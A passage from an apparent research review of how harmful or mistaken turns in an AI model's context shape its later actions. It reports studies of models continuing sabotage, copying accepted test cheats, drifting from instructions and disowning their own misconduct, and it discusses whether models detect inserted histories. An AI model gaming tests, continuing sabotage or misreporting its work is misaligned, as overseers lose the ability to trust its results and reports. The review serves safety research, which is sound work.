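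However, an agent may be more likely to repeat its own mistakes when they are deleted from its context. In one test, Qwen2.5-0.5B worked through 24 tasks, always choosing its most probable action. With the normal transcript, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the software deleted each failed call and its error message, the share rose to 80%. The deletion put the agent back in the situation that had produced the failure, and a model that always picks the most probable action will pick the same one again.

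Seeing its own failed call made this agent less likely to repeat it than seeing nothing did. In the first experiment, the researcher had chosen calls that the models were unlikely to make, which left plenty of room for their probability to rise. A mistake that a model makes by itself is already likely, so its probability has less room to rise. When the history was deleted, most of this agent's repetition came from whatever had made the call look right in the first place, which was still present. This is an extreme case, though, because the agent was a single tiny model with no randomness in its choices.

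### An answer to a different question

Copying explains why a model repeats a call or an answer, but it can't explain an effect on a question the model has not yet answered. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked for such an effect in 22 open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters. He asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether chess is a sport, wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of each conversation differed by only one token, so neither length nor format could affect the comparison.

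The first answer shifted the second in every model. Most of the shift depended on a single direction in each model's activations, much like the trait directions discussed earlier. When Armstrong removed that direction, at most 17% of the shift remained, while removing a random direction left most of it in place.

The same internal signal could push a model's next answer either way, and training can change which way it pushes as well as how strongly. In three base models, moving the activations a fixed distance along the signal's direction had the reverse of its usual effect on 0% to 21% of questions. The share was 14% to 49% in the instruction-tuned versions of those models, and 96% in one later version of Qwen3-4B. Changing only the system prompt reversed how that last model used the signal. The answers studied were opinions and judgments rather than mistakes, but the result suggests that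 an earlier answer doesn't always pull later ones towards itself.

### Whole conversations and agent tasks

In most of these experiments, researchers wrote the mistakes. Li and colleagues instead started from conversations that models had actually had, in which the user revealed a task piece by piece. They then replayed the user's messages with the models' replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged".

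Across 2,973 conversations with five models, this change raised the final score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks graded as right or wrong, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It raised scores by 0.223 on function-calling tasks but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.149. Some of the failures probably became successes by chance, because repeated runs of the same conversation sometimes gave different results even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

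The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one such change improved the result, though most individual changes did nothing. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation made almost no difference. In Dai and Patel's experiments, by contrast, harmful examples had much more influence when they came just before the request. In an ordinary task, an early misunderstanding can apparently do as much damage as a recent one, perhaps because later replies build on it.

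*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) found no general benefit from giving models a correct conversation history. Nine models played the controller in a recorded flight with 36 exchanges. In one version, each model's context contained its own earlier replies, and in the other it contained the real controller's. The researchers tried five prompts, from a one-line role to a long list of rules and examples, and scored each reply by its overlap with the real controller's words.

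Across all the prompts, the correct history raised the overlap score by only 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. With the longest prompt, it raised the score by 0.057, and all nine models improved. This prompt made the models overcautious, and they often answered just "Roger". Once a model had answered this way, it tended to do so again, even when the pilot needed an instruction. With the three simplest prompts, a model's own history did no measurable harm, although the models often gave wrong instructions.

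The correct history also led the models to make up more information. Their average score for avoiding this, as graded by a second model, fell from 2.9 to 2.4 out of 5. The real controller had mentioned winds and pressure settings, so the models began to mention them too, but they invented the values because they didn't have the real ones. A transcript with no mistakes can therefore still lead to false replies.

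Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks by reading another team's notes on failed runs. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much weaker evidence than the running-sum results, because they come from the researchers' own reading of the notes and nobody corrected the history to see whether the agent would recover. An agent that doesn't know how to search a shop will keep searching badly even if it can't see its earlier attempts.

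### From mistakes to misconduct

We can infer little about the coding agent from the size of these effects. In the running-sum experiment, the share of wrong replies reached 100%, far above the share of harmful turns in the agent's transcript. Thinking may also help less, because the agent might treat an earlier skipped test as a precedent when it reasons.

The biggest difference is that developers train models to get sums right but don't usually train them to resist a run of wrong sums in their own history. Models can learn this resistance. Nam and colleagues trained three small models on conversations with planted mistakes. After their own wrong replies, these models scored 43% higher on average than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the training didn't reliably help them correct mistakes over several real attempts.

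Safety training, by contrast, directly teaches models to refuse harmful acts. This can lead a model to break off from a harmful history, though it wouldn't help with a wrong total. The model may even become more careful after seeing harmful turns. But a skipped test may be too ambiguous to trigger what the model learned in safety training.

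## How models respond to earlier harmful actions

In several 2026 experiments, researchers put harmful actions into a model's context and recorded what it did next. The results ranged from no effect to the model almost always continuing the harmful actions, sometimes with the same model.

### Three harmful actions and a free choice

Rodríguez Salgado used the simplest design. He wrote 100 short scenarios in ten fields, including healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. Each scenario lists three harmful actions already taken and offers four options for the next one: repair the damage, pause for a review, continue, or go further. In one, a student has asked for a leaked exam, paid for it and planned their revision around it. The student can tell the instructor, set the exam aside and request a ruling, keep using it quietly, or share the answers with allies.

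Each of 17 models faced every scenario under two system prompts. The neutral prompt only asked for a choice. The other added one sentence requiring the model to stay consistent with the strategy in the history. Ten of the models chose a harmful option in these shares of the scenarios:

| Model | Neutral prompt | With the consistency sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 91% |
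| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 4% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 76% | 100% |

Under the neutral prompt, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a fourth harmful action after three earlier ones. This condition is the closest to accidental conditioning, since an ordinary agent has no instruction to imitate its past actions. When the added sentence told them to continue their earlier behavior, the same four models chose a harmful option at least 91% of the time. After three safe actions, that sentence led to harmful choices in at most 8% of scenarios for any model, so the high rates in these four models required both a harmful history and the instruction to continue it.

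Rodríguez Salgado's experiments don't show how much of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 76% under the neutral prompt is due to the history. He varied the number of harmful actions only with the consistency sentence present, so there is no neutral-prompt result after a harmless history for comparison. Part of the figure also reflects the order of the options, since it fell to 47% when he shuffled them.

With the consistency sentence in place, the number of harmful actions needed varied widely between models. One raised Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from 4% to 100% and left Gemini 3 Flash and both DeepSeek models at 72% or more. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at or below 3% after one but reached 76% after two, so the abstract's statement that it resists until the third is too favorable. In the mixed histories, the harmful actions appear to have come immediately before the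 choice. The experiment therefore can't show whether a harmful action matters as much when safe ones follow it, as they do for most of the coding agent's session.

The exact figures are uncertain. Opus 4.7 chose a harmful option 91% of the time in the main run but only about 70% of the time in the part of the study that varied the history, although the condition with three harmful actions seems to be the same in both. GPT-5.4 mini's figures were 22% and 5%. Rodríguez Salgado ran each scenario once per condition, so gaps of 20 points between models may not mean much.

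In the OpenAI and Anthropic families, the flagship models changed far more than the smaller models. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that the ability to follow demonstrations, which helps larger models with long tasks, also makes them better at continuing a harmful pattern. But the history alone had no effect on the four flagships, so the larger models may simply follow the system prompt more closely. Smaller models aren't always safer. In a scenario about hiding an outbreak from public health officials, 16 of the 17 models, including Haiku 4.5, chose a harmful option under the consistency prompt.

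Across all the scenarios, the affected models mostly continued the harmful behavior and seldom escalated it, although the abstract reports that they often escalate. Continuing scores 7 on the study's scale of harm and escalating scores 10, so the split can be calculated from each model's average. Sonnet 4.6 must have escalated in 5 of its 98 harmful choices, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 20 of 100. In one example of escalation, nine models chose to backdate a document so that a student's discarded data would look like a planned exclusion.

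The setting also differs from an agent's real work. The histories are short summaries that the author wrote and placed in the user's message, not tool calls that a model made. The models make only one decision, with reasoning switched off wherever the provider allowed it. The list of options also reminds the model that it could repair the damage, whereas nothing reminds the coding agent at step 41 that it could restore the skipped test.

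### Continuing someone else's work

The consistency sentence makes it unclear how much the history adds to an instruction. Comparing the results with a plain request for the same harmful act would help. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, made roughly this comparison with agents that could act. They built 20 scenarios around simulated systems for tasks such as refunds, software releases and medical communication. In each scenario, the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that commits a violation and a fourth that resolves the matter safely. A log that the agent can't alter records whether the violation took place.

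To make the transcripts, the researchers gave a harmful request to a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B with weakened refusals. It read the task, used both inspection tools and then called the harmful one. They cut the transcript there, before the call had run, and presented it to the model under test as its own preceding work. The only new message was "Continue". For comparison, the model under test also received the harmful request directly, and separately a legitimate task in the same system. The models carried out the violation at these rates:

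| Model | Legitimate task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

In three of the four models, the transcript led to harm more often than the request did, by 30 to 45 percentage points. The estimates are rough because each condition had only one run of 20 scenarios, but nearly all the scenarios whose outcome differed between the two conditions changed in the same direction.

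The first column is the wrong baseline for harmful turns that accumulate by accident, because the transcripts still contain the original harmful request, and a model that continues such a transcript is partly obeying a malicious user. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure, but it combines the effects of the inspection results, the appearance that the model had already agreed, and a harmful command waiting to run.

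The waiting command seems to have mattered a great deal. Wu and colleagues also tested the models on transcripts cut off about a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. GLM-5.3 Flash committed six violations in these 60 tests, all among the 22 transcripts that ended with a complete tool call. The other 38 ended partway through some reasoning or text. DeepSeek V4 Flash committed no violations after any of the shorter transcripts, but this wasn't resistance, because it never resolved the matter safely and either ran out of time or left the task unfinished.

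The coding agent would be in a similar position if a crash interrupted it between writing the command to skip the test and running it. But at step 41 the command has already run, and the agent has to come up with the next harmful action itself.

Tests of sabotage by Claude models gave much lower rates. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found no unprompted sabotage by four of Anthropic's models. When the models had to continue transcripts in which sabotage had already begun, Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. Wu and colleagues tested no Claude models, so the gap between the two studies may be due to differences in the models as much as in the transcripts.

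A history can also lead a model away from its instructions when nobody has asked for anything harmful. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) simulated a hedge fund whose system prompt told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted towards the low-emission companies, while every newer model kept to its instructions. The newer models then took over GPT-4o-mini's transcript for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly followed the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit. Favouring low-emission companies is not really misconduct, but the pressure was the same in both cases, so the inherited situation changed the behaviour of the models that drifted after the handover.

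In a variant of that setup where the goal switched partway through, several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini had bought. This counts as drift in the study. As with the skipped test, the earlier agent's choices persisted outside the transcript, in this case in the portfolio.

Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. A model spent 15 steps maximising profit, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, and so did Sonnet 4.5 when it could reason first. Every earlier action had been correct when the model took it.

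### Correct decisions as precedents

If correct decisions can also lead a model astray, harmful turns may owe some of their influence to being precedents and not to being harmful. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, isolated this effect with small models that handle requests on a user's device. In one task, the agent works through a queue of ten requests to delete old files. The seventh file is under a legal hold, so the agent must not delete it. In one version of the queue, the third file used to be under a similar hold that the legal department has since lifted, so deleting it is correct. In the other version, the third file is an ordinary one. Everything else is identical, and the effect of the precedent is

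$$\Delta = P(\text{violation} \mid \text{lifted hold earlier}) - P(\text{violation} \mid \text{ordinary file earlier}).$$

An agent that judged each file by its own status would have a $\Delta$ of zero. Across this task and two similar ones, about refunds and software packages, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning committed a violation in 5% of runs after an ordinary item and 53% after a correct precedent. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 violation in 192 runs to 45. All 13 models committed more violations after the precedent, but Seed-OSS-36B went only from 0 to 4 in 1,536 runs, which could easily be chance. The study reports each model at the sampling settings that gave the largest effect, so the typical effect is probably smaller.

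Tian and colleagues edited the history to test whether the agents were following their own earlier decisions. When they replaced the agent's deletion of the third file with a decision to skip it, the agent became more likely to skip the seventh file. The same edit to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model tested. The agents seem to have carried over a decision from one item to a similar one instead of checking whether the restriction still applied. Most of the models said the restricted item was allowed when asked for a verdict before acting.

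One precedent was enough, even with up to eight items between it and the restricted item, and three more precedents added little. In many-shot jailbreaking on harmful requests, by contrast, the first few examples have little effect.

Imitation is the better explanation for these violations. They can't come from the model inferring that the speaker breaks rules, because a correct deletion is no evidence of bad character. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents attend strongly to their own previous responses and imitate them as if they were worked examples, whether or not the task still calls for the same action. The imitation was stronger when the context was longer, even when the agent faced exactly the same situation.

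Suppose that at step 20 the user allows the coding agent to skip a test for a feature that no longer exists. The agent may then be more likely to skip the failing test at step 40 without asking, so conditioning can cause even the first harmful turn. A control transcript of honest work should therefore not contain an authorised skip, because it would hide part of the effect.

The models in this study were small enough to run on one graphics card, and the prompts didn't state the rule that made an item restricted. A larger model given an explicit rule has less need to rely on precedent.

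### Cheating after an accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), an explicit rule didn't prevent copying. Agents worked on Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding problems, each with one faulty test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents in a team could read a record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, the software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

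Vaid varied the number of teammates in the record whose cheating the software had accepted. These are the shares of agents that then cheated:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Again, the first example had most of the effect. It gave the agents working code that passed the faulty test and a sign that the system accepted such code. Both seem to matter. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of Luna agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Most still copied it, so the copying didn't depend entirely on approval. Approval also had an effect when there was no cheat to copy. Among Luna agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading only that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of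 68 in a team with an empty record and no such sentence.

None of the cheats in that table was the agent's own. In a separate experiment, Vaid showed Luna agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. The agents copied it in all 84 cases when it was presented as a teammate's and in 72 of 84 when it was presented as their own.

In the experiment closest to the coding agent's situation, Luna agents worked on two problems in the same conversation. On the first, they saw either a teammate's accepted cheat or an empty record. On the second, they all saw an empty record. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of the others.

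Both groups faced the same kinds of problem with the same faulty tests, so a lasting feature of the task can't explain the difference. It's harder to tell whether the teammate's cheating or the agent's own caused it. Almost every agent shown an accepted cheat in these experiments goes on to cheat, so by the second problem most of the transcripts must have contained both. Some agents in the comparison group had probably cheated on the first problem too, and if an agent's own cheats matter, the measured difference is too small.

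The effect depended on the agent seeing the transcript. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, it cheated in 39% of cases if the first agent had seen a cheat accepted and in 32% otherwise. The notes evidently left out most of what had made the first agent likely to cheat again.

Cheating didn't always carry over to a new problem. In networks of 256 agents where no agent's work was labeled, cheating spread to 30% of agents on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents on the second problem cheated. Possible reasons include the missing approval and a less tempting second problem.

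Agents also repeat cheats that they discovered themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games, and could cheat by finding a hidden solution. Models often needed several games to discover the cheat, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again, a pattern described as "addictive" in the paper. However, an agent that has found the solution knows where to look next time, and the models that cheat once are also the ones most willing to cheat. One could separate these causes by giving a model a note about where the solution is but no record of having used it, and measuring how often it cheats.

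### Spread to other kinds of misconduct

In all of these cases, the new harmful act closely resembled the old one. It would be more worrying if a few disabled tests also made an agent deceptive or reckless in general. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. They first saw it after training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it using only examples in the context. According to Liu and colleagues, Afonin and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritise the context made it stronger.

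In Liu and colleagues' experiments, earlier reckless advice rarely led to misaligned answers to unrelated questions unless the models were asked to continue in the same manner. This held even in genuine multi-turn conversations, where the advice was in the assistant's own earlier messages. Without the request, misaligned answers made up at most 4.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies and none of Grok 4.1's. With it, they made up 46% to 52% of Gemini's replies and 19% to 35% of Grok's. When asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended executing all of them on conviction.

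These rates come from a model that judged the replies, and it missed many misaligned ones. In a small sample of Gemini's replies after the request to continue, a human rater found all 11 misaligned, while the judge had flagged only 2. But the same rater found no misaligned replies among the 16 sampled from both models without the request, so the low rates there seem reliable.

When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the financial advice as worked examples, the share of its scored answers to other questions that were misaligned fell from 41% after two examples to 40% after eight, 27% after sixteen and 8% after sixty-four. More frequent refusals in longer contexts may partly explain the decline, but the test used only one set of examples, so the decline could also reflect which examples came later. In many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, the effect grows steadily as examples are added.

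The type of advice mattered too. Bad medical advice in the same format led to misaligned answers only 5% of the time. The discrimination examples from 2024 also failed to transfer to deception. Together, these results suggest that seeing one narrow kind of misconduct does not usually make a model misbehave more generally.

### When a few harmful turns are enough

Claude Sonnet 4.6's results vary widely across two of these studies. It never chose a harmful option after three harmful actions under Rodríguez Salgado's neutral prompt, it continued sabotage in 4% of the AI Security Institute's cases, and it chose harm 98% of the time when the prompt demanded consistency. For a model that resists a harmful history by default, being given a reason to continue seems to matter much more than a few extra harmful turns.

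A user can supply such a reason without meaning to, by telling the coding agent to handle the remaining failures the same way as before, which is close to the consistency sentence. The agent's tools can supply one too. After the agent skips a test, the test suite reports success, much like the automatic "accepted" label in Vaid's experiments. The transcript would then contain a cheat, an apparent approval and another failing test, which is nearly the situation in which one example was enough for most Luna agents.

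This would also explain why one example has a large effect in some studies and a small one in others. In Anil and colleagues' study, the first few harmful answers about violence gave the model no new ability and no permission. By contrast, an accepted cheat gives an agent a method it can use at once, and a released file seems to settle a question that the agent would otherwise have had to examine. If harmful turns work this way, behavior in a session can change sharply after the first one and change little with further copies.

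Reasoning before acting does not reliably protect models. It stopped self-conditioning in the running-sum task and helped Sonnet 4.5 adopt a new goal. But Vaid's Luna agents reasoned before they acted, and some of Vaid's agents cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy. Nobody has measured whether reasoning would lower the 91% to 98% figures or raise the zero figure for the flagship models in Rodríguez Salgado's study.

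Some models resisted even when conditions favoured copying. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another. Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage in the AI Security Institute's tests, but it gave in to the consistency sentence. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

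## Inserted histories and histories the model wrote itself

In most experiments so far, researchers wrote the bad turns or took them from another model, then presented them to the tested model as its own. But a coding agent that disables a test at step 40 wrote that turn itself. There are reasons to expect an inserted history to have either a weaker or a stronger effect than a self-written one.

### Why authorship might matter

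An inserted turn often doesn't read like the model's own writing. If a model infers from the transcript what kind of assistant is speaking, a turn in an unfamiliar style may be weaker evidence about how this assistant behaves. The model may also detect that the turn was inserted and disregard it.

Inserted turns also often lack the reasoning that led to the action. An agent partway through a long series of tool calls usually still has its earlier reasoning in context. If the coding agent reasoned at step 40 that the failing test was outdated, it can use the same excuse for the next failing test. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises shows how much a line of reasoning can matter. Anthropic reran an unreleased model from the point where it had recognised that its target was a real company. The model never backed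 off within ten turns when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated, but always did when they began it with a statement that the situation was real.

On the other hand, researchers can insert turns that the model would almost never write. As the calculation with Bayes' rule showed, such turns can make a model more harmful on average, while its own turns can't if it updates exactly. Gumaan's inserted tool calls likewise had more room to rise in probability than a model's own mistakes do. A coding agent that was already likely to skip a test may therefore change little after seeing the skipped test in its transcript.

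### Whether models notice inserted text

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell inserted text from their own. The team included researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, which uses inserted histories to test models for sabotage.

A model may reject harmful text because it is harmful, without noticing that somebody else wrote it. The researchers therefore tested trivial preferences, such as tea or coffee. They asked each model 1,527 questions, each in seven wordings, and kept only the questions where it chose the same option every time. Then they inserted text favouring the other option. The text was unfinished reasoning, about the first 25 words of an answer, or a complete earlier reply, which is the closest of the three to an inserted history. After the model responded, they asked whether it had written all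 of the earlier text itself.

Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserted reasoning, 35% of the answer openings and 9% of the complete replies. It never flagged its own unaltered text as inserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the reasoning and 66% of the openings. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had some ability to detect the insertions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none.

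The high figures for reasoning partly reflect the method. Some providers don't allow anyone to insert hidden reasoning, so the researchers put it in the visible reply between special tags. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged such text, it cited the unusual structure 97% of the time.

In these tests, each model had written the misleading text itself, on request. When other models rephrased the text in their own styles, the odds of detection rose about fivefold for Opus 4.5, sixfold for Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Haiku 4.5, but didn't rise for Gemini 3 Flash. Many studies of harmful histories use another model's text, so Claude models may notice the insertion more often in those studies. A weaker detector can also respond to style if it's odd enough. Gemma 3 27B flagged a third of the texts rewritten as pirate talk, although Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 still flagged almost none.

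The main tests probably understate what the models can do, because the models had to answer immediately. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, its balanced accuracy on complete replies rose from near chance to about 70%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing gives 50%.

Models' answers about whether an agent transcript was their own depended heavily on things other than authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful coding run by Sonnet 4.5 as its own and added that it remembered "the whole thinking process". Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost every coding run, including most of its own successful ones. Some models were more likely to claim a run when it had succeeded. A coding agent that disabled a test might therefore say it didn't, simply because the act looks bad.

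Wang and colleagues showed models 500 synthetic agent transcripts with serious misconduct, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights to an outside system. In 88% of cases, Opus 4.5 answered that someone had inserted the earlier messages. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers had no comparable transcripts of misconduct by Opus 4.5 itself, so they couldn't measure how often it would wrongly say that its own messages had been inserted.

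Models rarely point out an inserted turn unprompted. In another test, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models to continue. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked that a turn wasn't theirs.

### Whether noticing changes behaviour

If detecting an insertion makes a model ignore it, experiments with inserted histories will underestimate the effect of histories the model wrote itself. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured resistance, where the model's final answer departs from the inserted position. Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across models and types of insertion (correlation 0.08).

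With complete earlier replies, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference without flagging anything in 28% of trials, and flagged the reply but still complied in 4%. With answer openings, it flagged the text but still complied in 28% of trials.

Resistance depended mainly on what the text argued for. In each of the eight models, the odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text contradicted the model's usual preference than when it agreed. Rephrasing the text in another model's style made Claude models much more likely to notice it but had no consistent effect on whether they followed it.

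Noticing inserted text may still help a model resist it, even though the two are only weakly correlated across models. When the system prompt warned Opus 4.5 about inserted text, its detection rate rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and its resistance by 17 to 45. But the warning also told the model to refuse to be steered by text that wasn't its own, so the increase in resistance may come from that instruction rather than from greater awareness.

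The results most relevant to harmful histories come from 331 questions about ethics and traits such as power-seeking and deception. Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning on 87% of these, compared with 49% of the everyday questions. Yet its balanced accuracy at detecting the insertion fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. When it objected explicitly, it attributed the problem to the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one case it wrote that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

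This suggests that models abandon inserted misconduct mostly because they object to the content. They might object to their own misconduct in the same way, which would make tampering less of a problem for these experiments than the detection rates imply. But an agent that skipped a test was willing to do so in that situation, so it may object less to a skipped test than to misconduct a researcher invented.

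### The common cause in natural transcripts

Using transcripts that models wrote themselves avoids the problem of authorship, but a lasting cause, such as a contradictory test, can again produce both the first harmful turn and the later ones. A numerical example shows how large this confounding effect can be.

Suppose that 10% of an agent's tasks have contradictory tests. The agent cheats at half of its opportunities on those tasks and at 1% of its opportunities on the rest, and one cheat has no effect on the next. The agent will then cheat at the second opportunity in 43% of the runs where it cheated at the first, and in 3.6% of the other runs. The rate is about twelve times as high after a first cheat because those runs are much more likely to involve tasks with contradictory tests.

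Researchers could compare runs on tasks of equal difficulty, but they can't always tell from a log what made cheating more likely. A slow tool, an impatient remark from the user or a bad plan in the first few steps could each have this effect for the rest of the session. Two runs of the same task can also diverge long before the first harmful turn.

### Branching a real run

An experiment can solve this problem by starting from a run in which the model misbehaved by itself. The researchers cut the transcript just after the harmful turn and make a second copy, in which a harmless turn replaces only that one. The same model then continues each copy many times. If $h$ is everything that came before the turn, the effect of the harmful turn is

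$$\Delta = P(\text{later harm} \mid h, \text{harmful turn}) - P(\text{later harm} \mid h, \text{harmless turn}).$$

Both copies have the same task, user and earlier steps, so none of these can explain a difference between them. If the two turns are about equally long, length can't explain it either.

The best source for the harmless turn is the model itself. The researchers can rerun step 40 from the same starting point until the agent repairs the code honestly, then use that turn along with its reasoning. Both versions are then in the model's own style, and the model should also have trouble telling that someone has edited the transcript. When Wang and colleagues inserted text imitating Opus 4.5's normal answers, the model's detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%.

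Both copies need new continuations, because a run chosen for its misconduct is likely to show less of it on a second try, whatever the researchers change. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, found such a drop when they replayed parts of real conversations that they had selected for harmful replies, most of them from GPT-4o. The rate of behaviours such as endorsing a delusion was 86% in the original replies and 50% when GPT-4o answered again at the same points. Part of the drop may come from system prompts or stored memories that the replay lacked. If researchers kept the rest of the original run to save compute and generated only the harmless branch, the whole drop would look like a benefit of the harmless turn.

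Because skipping the test also changes the files, the software should restore identical files in both copies, then present the same new failing test. A third copy could keep the skip in the files but erase it from the transcript.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in later harm from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 200 continuations per copy. It would need about 2,300 per copy to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment on many runs, since a single run shows the effect in only one situation.

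No study cited here has replaced a harmful turn that the model wrote itself. Li and colleagues came close by replacing single replies in real conversations that had gone badly, but those conversations involved ordinary tasks. Tian and colleagues replaced an agent's decision to delete a file, but that decision was correct. Anthropic reran real harmful sessions, but changed the evidence and instructions and left the earlier harmful turns in place.

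### Bing's chat limits and OpenAI's statements

Without that experiment, records of deployed systems are the main evidence of what happens outside the laboratory. The earliest well-known case is Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Prakash (2023) reported on 17 February, when the chatbot was just over a week old, that Microsoft was considering limits on its use. Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses* reports that Bing had told one user that he and his wife didn't love each other. Microsoft then capped chats at 5 questions per session and 50 per day. Search Engine Land reported that Microsoft began to relax the caps five days later.

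TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* quotes two explanations from Microsoft for Bing's hostile replies. Sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Bing's own earlier hostile replies could also have contributed. A cap of five questions limits all three, so even a sharp drop in hostile replies wouldn't show which of them mattered.

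A lasting cause could also explain one of the conversations. Bing insisted that the year was still 2022 and eventually accused the user of being "wrong, confused, and rude". Its earlier replies may have led it to keep repeating this claim. But a model whose training data contained little or nothing from 2023 might make the same mistake each time the user objected, regardless of its earlier replies.

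In August 2025, OpenAI said that safeguards can weaken in long conversations, but it gave no figures and did not explain the cause. The conversation's length, the user's persistence, or a gradual slide in ChatGPT's own replies could each explain its suicide hotline example. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), focuses on signs of risk that may build up over many of the user's messages.

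OpenAI has somewhat better evidence about agents, because it tested an intervention. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This supports forgetting as a cause of late misbehaviour, but it doesn't exclude conditioning, since the training may also have taught the model to give instructions more weight than its own earlier actions. OpenAI also replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, but to test a new monitoring system, not to find the cause.

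### Logs of delusional conversations

Chat logs from people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots contain long histories of bad replies that the models wrote themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers had another model label each message for behaviours such as declaring love or claiming to be sentient.

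The user's influence is easy to see in these logs. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, though the researchers point out that such messages could be a cause or a result of long conversations. Everyone in the sample had come to harm, so the logs can't show how often similar conversations end well.

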